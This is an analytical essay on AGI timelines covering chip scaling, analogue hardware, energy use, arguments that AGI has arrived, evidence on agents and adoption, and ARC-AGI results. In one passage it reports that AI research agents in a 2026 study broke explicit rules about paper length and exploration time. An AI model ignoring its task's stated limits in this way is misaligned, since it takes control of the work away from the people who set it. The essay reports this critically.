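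Dettmers also thinks the transformer is close to the best design physics allows. Useful processing has to move information from distant places to one place and combine it there, and a transformer does both in about the simplest way. He therefore expects little from new network designs, whether people or machines invent them.

Dettmers next claims that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, as the scaling laws imply for training. He believes the same is true of ideas, because most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones and add less each time. For years, chips also improved exponentially, which offset the growing need for resources.

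He thinks this stopped around 2018, when graphics processors (GPUs) reached their best performance for the money. He says manufacturers have since added features that can each help only once, such as special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Based on his own research on number formats, he is convinced that further changes would only trade memory use against speed. He expects improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, after which costs would rise exponentially. In December 2025, he concluded that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

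The essay's title goes further than this, partly because Dettmers defines AGI as able to do all human tasks, including economically useful physical work, and he thinks data for robots is too expensive to collect. A machine that did most intellectual work as well as a capable person wouldn't meet his definition. He does expect AI to be useful almost everywhere. He later disclosed that a model had written more than 95 percent of the essay from his dictation.

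### Whether chips have stopped improving

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers of AI chips get per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Epoch measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Doing twice as many operations with half as many bits leaves this measure unchanged, so the growth is not just the result of using numbers with fewer bits.

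Epoch also calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That comparison is a little unfair to Dettmers, because it includes improvements from before 2018. The GB300 is about 3.6 times as cost-effective as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 29 percent a year. Progress may have slowed, but it didn't stop in 2018.

Dettmers could object that Epoch uses the peak figures on manufacturers' specification sheets, which a chip never reaches when it has to wait for data. Epoch acknowledges the problem, and the evidence on memory supports him. Between the H100 and the GB300, memory bandwidth grew only about 2.4-fold per chip, and the GB300 also costs more. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, found that memory's share of spending on components rose from 52 to 63 percent in under two years, while the share spent on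 the parts that do the arithmetic stayed near 13 percent.

Memory is also scarce. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the shortage to manufacturers' difficulty expanding output quickly enough. Even so, the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown about fourfold a year. Companies can still add capacity by making more chips, even when each chip improves slowly.

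How long they can afford to do that depends on the disputed rate of improvement. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year to sustain that growth. In Epoch's data, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on these chips at the end of 2025. In the table, the 2.5-fold growth continues from that level.

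| Computing power of new chips, compared with the end of 2025 | Years needed | Yearly spending if chips keep improving | Yearly spending if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | $0.9 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 100 times | 5.0 | $3.2 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 | $12 trillion | $240 trillion |

Dettmers is right that exponential growth becomes unaffordable soon after chips stop improving. Even then, spending $2.4 trillion a year in mid-2028 would take about 2 percent of world output, which is somewhat under $120 trillion a year. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, growth remains affordable into the early 2030s.

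### Unused capacity and the first year of the deadline

Dan Fu, who leads research on kernels at the AI cloud company Together AI, published a reply a week after the essay. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu says that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that models often use less than 10 percent when answering users. He expects software designed around the hardware, and training with 4-bit numbers, to recover much of the unused capacity.

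Engineers have already made gains of this kind. In benchmarks published by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, software updates alone raised the utilisation of H100s training a GPT-3-sized model from 34 to 54 percent during 2024. But the unused capacity is limited. Pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, so raising utilisation from 20 to 100 percent, which would multiply useful computing by five, would equal 14 months of growth. Reaching a more realistic 50 percent would equal eight months. Chips also spend some of their idle time waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers started from.

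Fu also argued that developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, so those models couldn't show what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips would do. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but no plateau followed. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

It is less clear that scaling caused this progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and Dettmers had allowed for progress from research and software. He warned that expensive hardware becomes a liability if better methods contribute more than scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. If hardware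 contributed a factor of about 1.5, competition and algorithms together contributed a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. These figures are for matching an earlier result, though, and beating the best current result may still take far more compute.

The supply of computing hardware has also kept growing. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. In November, SemiAnalysis described the American data-centre construction planned for 2027 as largely settled. The plans for 2028 were less certain, mainly because of a possible long freeze on permits in Texas. Dettmers gave himself until the end of 2027, and the first year of that period has nearly passed without a hardware limit stopping growth. The nearest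 threat to construction is political.

### Computing with the behaviour of circuits

A reader commented on Dettmers's essay that he had ignored analogue hardware, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Naveen Rao is betting on a form of it because he thinks electricity will run short. According to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, leading AI chips have improved at about that rate. Even with that improvement, if the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need grows 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years.

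Rao compares running neural networks on digital computers to calculating the flow of air over a wing instead of measuring it on a model in a wind tunnel. Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired AI Chips* calls the company's project a "silicon wind tunnel". The company's engineers want circuits that naturally behave like neurons, so that the physics of the circuit produces the answer.

Oscillators, which are circuits that repeat a cycle, are the company's main example. A standard equation for a group of them, the Kuramoto model, gives the speed at which oscillator *i* moves through its cycle:

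dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is oscillator *i*'s position in its cycle, and ωᵢ is its natural speed. *K*ᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator *j* pulls oscillator *i* towards *j*'s position. In a network of these oscillators, the input would set the starting positions, the circuit would settle, and the final positions would be the output. Training would adjust the parameters, which are the connection strengths *K*.

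With 1,000 oscillators, there are about a million such pulls. A digital computer would have to calculate all of them at each small time step, which comes to about a billion calculations over 1,000 steps. In a physical circuit, all the pulls act at once. If the connections also store the parameters, the circuit doesn't need to fetch them from memory.

This is also an answer to Dettmers's claim about the transformer. In *The next substrate for intelligence*, a presentation for Unconventional AI, Krishnamoorthy says researchers use matrix multiplication because existing chips do it well, and chip makers optimize for it because researchers use it. The transformer could therefore be nearly ideal for today's chips but a poor design for others.

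Rao founded the company with MeeLan Lee, Sara Achour and Michael Carbin. Briefly's *Unconventional AI scores $475M to tackle AI's energy problem* reports that the company raised $475 million in its first round from Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, Jeff Bezos and others. Sourcery puts its value at $4.5 billion. Investors probably gave weight to Rao's record, since Intel bought his chip company Nervana for more than $400 million and Databricks bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion.

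The company's technical results are much smaller. Its system Un-0 generates images with oscillators, but the oscillators are only simulated in software. The Next Web calls the gap between that and a working chip "vast" and notes that the company has fewer than 50 employees. A simulation can show that oscillators can learn a task, but it can't show that they save energy, because a digital computer is still doing all the calculations.

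Krishnamoorthy gives the company's goal as a thousandfold gain in efficiency within five years. At 40 percent a year, ordinary chips would improve about fivefold in that time, so the new ones would have to beat them by a factor of nearly 190. There are several reasons to doubt that they will:

- Noise and small manufacturing differences affect analogue circuits, so parameters that work on one chip may not work on another.
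- Converting signals between analogue and digital form uses energy.
- A model with 70 billion parameters would need as many physical connections. If the chip reloaded a smaller set from memory, it would bring back the cost of moving data.
- Nobody has shown that oscillators can match a transformer at language.

Lightspeed defends its investment by claiming that computers are a factor of 10 billion from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, while an H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation at its peak, so the gap is a factor of about 250 million. Since such an operation normally erases many bits, the room for improvement is smaller still. It remains enormous, but we can't infer from the limit whether anyone can build a machine that comes near it.

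Other researchers propose less radical changes. Purdue University's *Rethinking AI hardware to meet growing energy demands* (2026) describes a review, led by Purdue's Kaushik Roy, of brain-inspired hardware meant to overcome the "memory wall", the gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast memory supplies them with data.

### A brain and a training run

The brain is the usual evidence that much better hardware is possible. NIST, the American standards institute, credits it with the equivalent of 10^18 operations a second on 20 watts, while the Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts for the same number. But Frontier does high-precision arithmetic, and the brain would be only about 36,000 times as energy-efficient as an H100 using 16-bit numbers. The brain's figure is also very uncertain. If 10^15 operations a second were enough to match the brain, it would be only 36 times as efficient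 as the H100.

Comparing the energy a brain and a model use to learn avoids the need to count the brain's operations. At 20 watts, a brain uses 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years. SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 was trained for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 A100 chips. Each chip can draw 400 watts, so together they would have used about 18,000 megawatt-hours. Doubling that to account for servers, networking and cooling gives roughly 36,000 megawatt-hours. OpenAI hasn't published its own figure.

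| What counts for the person over 18 years | Energy | GPT-4's training divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain, at 20 watts | 3.2 MWh | About 11,500 |
| The whole body, at 100 watts | 16 MWh | About 2,300 |
| All the fuel and electricity an average American uses, at about 80 MWh a year | 1,400 MWh | About 25 |

Later models would compare worse with the brain on energy use. A training run with 20 times GPT-4's compute would use about 400,000 megawatt-hours on H100s, even though they do about 1.8 times as many operations per joule as A100s. That is about as much as 130,000 human brains use in 18 years.

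The comparison changes when the training energy is divided among a model's users, since a company pays for it only once, as it does for the training data. If 100 million people use GPT-4, each person's share is about 0.36 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in 18 hours. For a popular model, the energy used to answer questions soon matters more than the energy used to train it.

That energy depends heavily on how many users share each chip. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,400 watts and produce 48 tokens a second for a single user, or 29 joules per token. With 300 users sharing each fetch of the model's weights, the ideal figure falls to 0.1 joules. If the chips use only 5 percent of their peak arithmetic, in line with Fu's estimate, the figure is about 2 joules. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, and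 the brain uses 6 joules per token.

An efficient service can therefore already produce text with less energy than a brain. The advantage disappears if the model writes a long chain of reasoning first. Ten thousand hidden tokens at 2 joules each use as much energy as a brain does in 17 minutes, far more than a person would need for a question they could answer in one minute.

### Slower scaling or a missing principle

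A hardware limit would restrict how much training an inefficient learner gets, but it wouldn't show that the learner lacks a principle of learning. Suppose present methods could reach human level with 1,000 times the computing power of 2025, and spending stopped growing. Reaching that level of computing power would take about 17 years if chips improved 49 percent a year, and about 27 years if they improved 29 percent a year. Hardware alone could therefore cause the twenty-year wait that Sutskever and Patel allow for, even if no discovery about learning were needed. Nobody knows whether the actual requirement is ten times, 1,000 times or a million times the computing power of 2025.

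The brain doesn't settle the question either, because its hardware and way of learning differ from a data centre's. But it does show that physics allows human intelligence on 20 watts. Dettmers's argument is therefore about what digital chips can do at an affordable price, and it might not apply to a new kind of chip.

If Rao's company reached its thousandfold goal, supporters of every position would benefit. Supporters of near-term scaling would gain the equivalent of about five years' growth in pre-training compute. Researchers looking for a better learning method could test more ideas, including networks that, like the brain, are much larger relative to the data they learn from. Companies that consider existing systems good enough could run many more copies of them on the same amount of electricity.

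Running costs matter even if the problem of intelligence is solved. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a hypothetical remotely controlled robot that needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to run in real time. At 700 watts each, the chips for one robot would draw 7 megawatts, and people would keep most physical jobs however capable the software was. Cheaper computing would remove that obstacle, but even a thousandfold improvement in chips would not shorten the wait for the result of a month-long project.

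## The claim that existing systems are enough

Some people who say that existing systems are enough mean that today's systems already are human-level AI. Others mean that these systems need no further breakthrough to do most of the economic work of human-level AI, only engineering and adoption. Someone can hold either view without the other. For example, a philosopher may think a chatbot has general intelligence but not trust it to run a payroll, while a payroll company may give most of its work to software that nobody there considers intelligent.

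### Arguments that AGI has already arrived

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 article by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compared that year's chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike earlier calculating machines, it could be programmed for almost any calculation. They think language models made a similar advance. Earlier AI programs each did one job, as Deep Blue did with chess. The new models covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, worked in dozens of languages and could handle images and sound. They could also learn a new task from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. This ability matters most to the argument because it lets users set tasks that no designer foresaw.

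They claim that the models were competent at almost any information task people can do, as long as someone can pose and answer it in language and measure the result. That condition leaves out a lot of office work, such as calming an angry client or deciding which project to drop. They acknowledge that the models invented citations and made arithmetic mistakes. They also accept that a model which passes a law exam isn't qualified to be a lawyer, since developers often tune models to the exam's questions.

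The comparison with ENIAC is also weaker than it looks. Mathematicians can prove that a programmable machine, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can. So the computers that came after ENIAC were faster, larger and easier to use, but not more general. Nobody has a similar proof for intelligence. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing had a clear idea of universal computation but may not have applied it to intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention that a neural network can approximate any computable function, but that shows only that suitable parameters exist, not how much data a developer would need to find them.

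In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) described Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay as one of many premature announcements. He has long argued that AI needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any definition of AGI that requires such machinery. If a critic claims instead that a system without it will fail, they argue that a good enough test can prove the critic wrong.

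*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, resolves much of the disagreement by grading generality and performance separately. It classes ChatGPT as general but places it on the lowest of five performance levels, "emerging", which covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. No general system had then reached the next level, "competent", which requires matching at least the median skilled adult. "Human-level AI" usually means something much closer to "competent", so the 2023 essay was right about breadth but gives little indication of when AI will do people's work.

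By February 2026 the models were much better, and their defenders could claim more for them. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they say that such a system needn't be perfect, master every field, think as people do or surpass them.

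They then rank the evidence in tiers, as one might when judging a person. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 study judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. In their view, the leading models had reached the lower two tiers. They consider it biased to deny that these models have general intelligence, because people get credit for it on much weaker evidence.

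The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees in the Daily Nous discussion. In principle, an enormous table with a reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that it isn't bias to draw different conclusions about a person and a computer that give the same answers.

Maudlin's objection matters in practice, even to an employer who doesn't care what is inside the machine. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. Someone with an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn to run a shop's till in a morning, so the medal is evidence of how they would do on tasks they haven't been tested on. A medal is weaker evidence of how a model would do on other tasks. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*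 (2026) recounts, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that developers can produce skill with enough training data, without the system gaining any general ability to reason. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks don't test everything general intelligence needs, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person.

The tiers also rank achievements by how hard they are for people, but the order of difficulty is different for models. A model that does well on olympiad problems may still struggle to operate an ordinary program through a computer's screen, which most office workers do easily.

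The conclusion also depends on what counts as a cognitive task. If learning a job over several months counts as one, current models lack a large part of what the *Nature* piece's definition of AGI requires. Daniel Story, another commenter on the piece, notes that it defines AGI by what humans can do, but calls it anthropocentric to object that some of those things require a body. The piece similarly dismisses the objection that models lack independence, comparing a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the piece slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many readers take to mean a machine that can do people's jobs.

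Jensen Huang's claim that AGI has been achieved uses a definition supplied by his interviewer, Lex Fridman. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asks how long it will take before AI can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and suggests between five and twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replies. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asks whether an AI system could run such a company, Huang says it is possible because Fridman "didn't say forever". He suggests that an agent might create a little app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it goes out of business.

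The arithmetic is right, since two billion customers would bring in a billion dollars. But Huang is describing a lucky hit. He says he couldn't have predicted any of the similar successes of the early internet. If enough agents launch apps, one app may take off even if the agent that made it can't manage anything. Huang also puts the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at zero, which drops most of "grow and run" from Fridman's definition.

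Huang's other remarks suggest that he doesn't expect AI to replace his staff. In another interview that week, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens (TechSpot, 2026). He told Fridman that Nvidia would employ more software engineers and gave radiology as a precedent. By his account, computers became better than people at reading scans around 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew because hospitals could treat more patients. If he is right, AI can be superhuman at an important part of a job without replacing the people who do it.

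### An agent that figures things out

Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, by the investors Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, is the clearest statement of the claim about economic work. Grady and Huang say they have no authority to offer a technical definition, and define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They think this ability requires three things, which AI acquired one at a time. Pre-training gave models the knowledge behind ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning followed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Iteration, or working towards an answer through repeated attempts, came around the end of 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code became able to work for hours, correct their own mistakes and decide what to do next.

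Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to lead relations with outside software developers. The person must be technical enough for senior engineers to respect and must enjoy being on Twitter. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It searches LinkedIn for people with suitable job titles at competing companies. It finds hundreds, but the titles don't show who is good.
2. It looks for conference talks on YouTube instead, finds more than 50 speakers and keeps those whose talks got a strong response.
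3. It checks the speakers' Twitter accounts. Half are inactive or only repost company material, but about a dozen have a real following.
4. It looks for people who have posted less over the past three months, which can mean that they are losing interest in their jobs. Three names remain.
5. It rules out one who has just announced a new job and another whose own company has just raised money. The third works at a company that recently laid off marketing staff.
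6. It drafts an email to her that mentions her latest talk and suggests an informal conversation.

The search takes 31 minutes. Unlike a fixed script, the agent changes its plan after the first step, and today's agents can plausibly do that. But the story ends with the draft, and Grady and Huang don't say whether the candidate replied or would have been good at the job. She may have posted less for another reason, such as having a baby. A recruiter would learn over time which guesses were right and make better ones, while the agent would use the same rule again unless someone recorded the result and gave it to the agent next time.

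Grady and Huang accept that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and go confidently in the wrong direction, but think these failures are becoming easier to fix. They also list companies offering AI agents that customers can already "hire" as lawyers, recruiters and other specialists. Sequoia has invested in several of these companies.

The essay's forecast doesn't fit its title. Grady and Huang estimate that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, and expect them to handle tasks that take an expert a full day by 2028 and a full year by 2034. A capable employee can work for much longer than 30 minutes without being checked, so if AGI has to do most of what such an employee does, their forecast puts it some time between 2028 and 2034. They expect this progress to come from more RL and better harnesses, which makes their view a version of near-term scaling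 with a longer timeline.

### Notes in place of learning

An agent's parameters don't change while it works, so the harness has to supply whatever the agent should remember. The simplest method is a memory file, in which the model writes down useful information, such as the command that starts a test program. The harness adds the file to the model's input at the start of the next session. With retrieval, the harness keeps a larger collection of documents, searches it for passages related to the current question and adds only those to the input. A long context, with room for perhaps a million tokens, lets the model work from whole documents. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary of the work so far and continues from that, which engineers call compaction.

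Coding suits this arrangement unusually well. A new session can see most of what earlier sessions did from the code and the record of past changes, and tests can catch a wrong note. This is probably one reason coding agents became useful before other kinds.

In other work, the summaries have to preserve more information. Suppose each compaction keeps 95 percent of the details that will matter later, and every detail has the same chance of being lost each time. After 10 compactions, 60 percent of those details remain, and after 30, only 21 percent. The harness can also save the full record, but then the model has to identify when it contains something worth looking up.

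People who rely on these methods assume that poor data efficiency stops mattering once a model has been trained. Chen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a master who took ten years to learn the game is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess because its rules stay the same. If the rules changed every year, the faster learner would soon be the better player. Similarly, slow learning doesn't matter once a model can translate standard contracts, but it is more of a problem in running sales for a company that keeps changing its products.

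### Agents on open-ended work

An agent can also have a lesson in its notes and fail to act on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, credits for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

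Most of the failures concerned iteration, the ingredient that Sequoia's essay says agents had just acquired. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed their approach. They sent drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds without getting an acceptance. The AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. The agents also broke explicit rules about paper length and how much time to spend exploring. Each finished with hours left and more than half its model budget unspent.

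Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first harness probably wasn't the main cause. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them. But Grady and Huang had already listed AI researcher among the jobs that GPT-5.2 and Claude could do, and the models tested here were later ones.

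The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests paid work more directly. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5 percent of them. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than about 11 hours, so agents that worked reliably for only 30 minutes could hardly have done well. The result is a year old and came before the improvement in coding agents that the Sequoia essay describes, so it is more useful as a baseline for measuring progress than as a guide to what agents can do now.

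### From code to finished software

The best evidence on how much useful output people get from AI comes from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and manage code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete a task independently. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

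| Stage of production | Output, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. In a simplified, single-stage version of their model, with equal weight on both inputs, the formula is:

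output = (½ *A*^−3 + ½ *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the work done with AI and *H* is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If *A* rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.24, and an infinite *A* would raise it only to 1.26. But if *A* is 2.8 and people also become twice as productive at reviewing and releasing software, output reaches 2.27. On these assumptions, help with the later stages raises output far more than writing code even faster does.

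The economists also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. The share of new apps that fail to find even a modest audience has risen. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The 50-cent app with billions of users that Jensen Huang described would stand out in these figures.

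Some of the extra code may be going into software that companies write for themselves, which the marketplaces don't show. In the latest McKinsey survey of AI in business, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), about a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. The 1,719 respondents answered in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, they came from 97 countries, and 36 percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue.

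Large organisations are adopting agents quickly. In those with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent of respondents said they were using agents beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. But only 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before, and only 6 percent said it had brought significant value and at least 5 percent of profit.

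By contrast, 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive, though METR's trial with programmers showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

Respondents have also predicted job losses more often than they have reported them. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. In 2026, 39 percent expected a reduction over the next year. If the same proportion of these predictions comes true, about 17 percent will report one in 2027.

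### Whether slow adoption explains the results

A common reply is that adoption lags behind capability, so profits would probably be modest even if the models were good enough. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the McKinsey survey, thinks organisations are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the reply, but the survey can't show whether redesign caused the gains, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign. One respondent in five also said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

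Slow adoption can't explain every disappointing result. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had money, time and full access to a computer, and no manager obstructed them. The Remote Labor Index didn't require any company to change how it worked either. In both cases the work wasn't good enough. The software figures are harder to interpret. People review AI-written code partly because it contains mistakes, but they also review code from good colleagues, so review would cause some delay even with human-level AI.

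Patel raised a stronger objection in his December 2025 essay. He argued that if models were like human workers, companies would adopt them very quickly, because an AI worker should be easier to bring in than a new employee. Companies routinely hire strangers without redesigning the business, so having to redesign it for AI suggests that the models still lack something an ordinary employee has. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because employers can rely on references and contracts when they hire a person, and they have nothing as well established for an agent that might leak customer data. But those worries apply less to low-risk work that people already do remotely, and adoption there should be fast if the models are good enough.

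Demirer and colleagues also provide some evidence that, for programmers at least, much of the improvement came from better models and tools rather than from people learning to use the same tools better. The estimated increase in commits rose from 40 percent with autocomplete to 140 percent with the first kind of agent and 180 percent with both kinds, and the effects followed the timing of major model launches. These results are compatible with needing no further breakthrough, because none of the launches replaced the basic method, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI developers could stop improving the models and rely on adoption.

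## How the predictions have fared

François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training can produce skill without general ability, in which case high skill doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. Suppose two people with the same background become equally good at a card game, one after three hands and the other after 300. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, although someone who only watched them play afterwards couldn't tell.

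With this definition, people can test the long-research position's main complaint, that machines learn inefficiently. Chollet built a test called ARC-AGI to do this. The dates of many AI forecasts have also passed, and comparing them with what happened provides a broader check on all three positions.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

A puzzle in the original ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the player has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists rules such as removing everything except the largest structure, or moving objects as if gravity pulled them. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds on average.

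The test stayed hard for AI for about five years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models trained only to predict text did badly even as they grew, and AI began to do well only with the reasoning models of late 2024. Chollet was therefore right that larger pre-training runs wouldn't be enough. But developers overcame this by adding reinforcement learning and thinking time to the same kind of model, as supporters of scaling would have recommended.

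High scores on the puzzles have since become harder to interpret. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt showed the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. The model still matched the numbers to ARC-AGI's colours in its reasoning, so its training data probably included a lot of ARC-AGI material. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on the correct solutions.

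Researchers at Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76 percent of the original public puzzles, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The same approach solved about 17 percent of the puzzles in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. The network can't do anything else, so it has the kind of skill without generality that Chollet had warned about.

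### How ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people

The third version, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones.

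Each game has several levels. For every level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with the number a person needed:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the model's number of actions, and *h* is roughly the median number for people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as *h* scores 25 percent (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). At five times *h* it would score 4 percent, and ARC Prize stops the run there to save money. A model that takes fewer actions than *h* can score slightly above 100 percent on a level, but this can't make up for levels it doesn't finish. Later levels count more, because a player can sometimes pass the first by luck. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move.

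An average person would score well below 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. People get nothing for levels they don't finish, and about half of those who do finish use more actions than the median.

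### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

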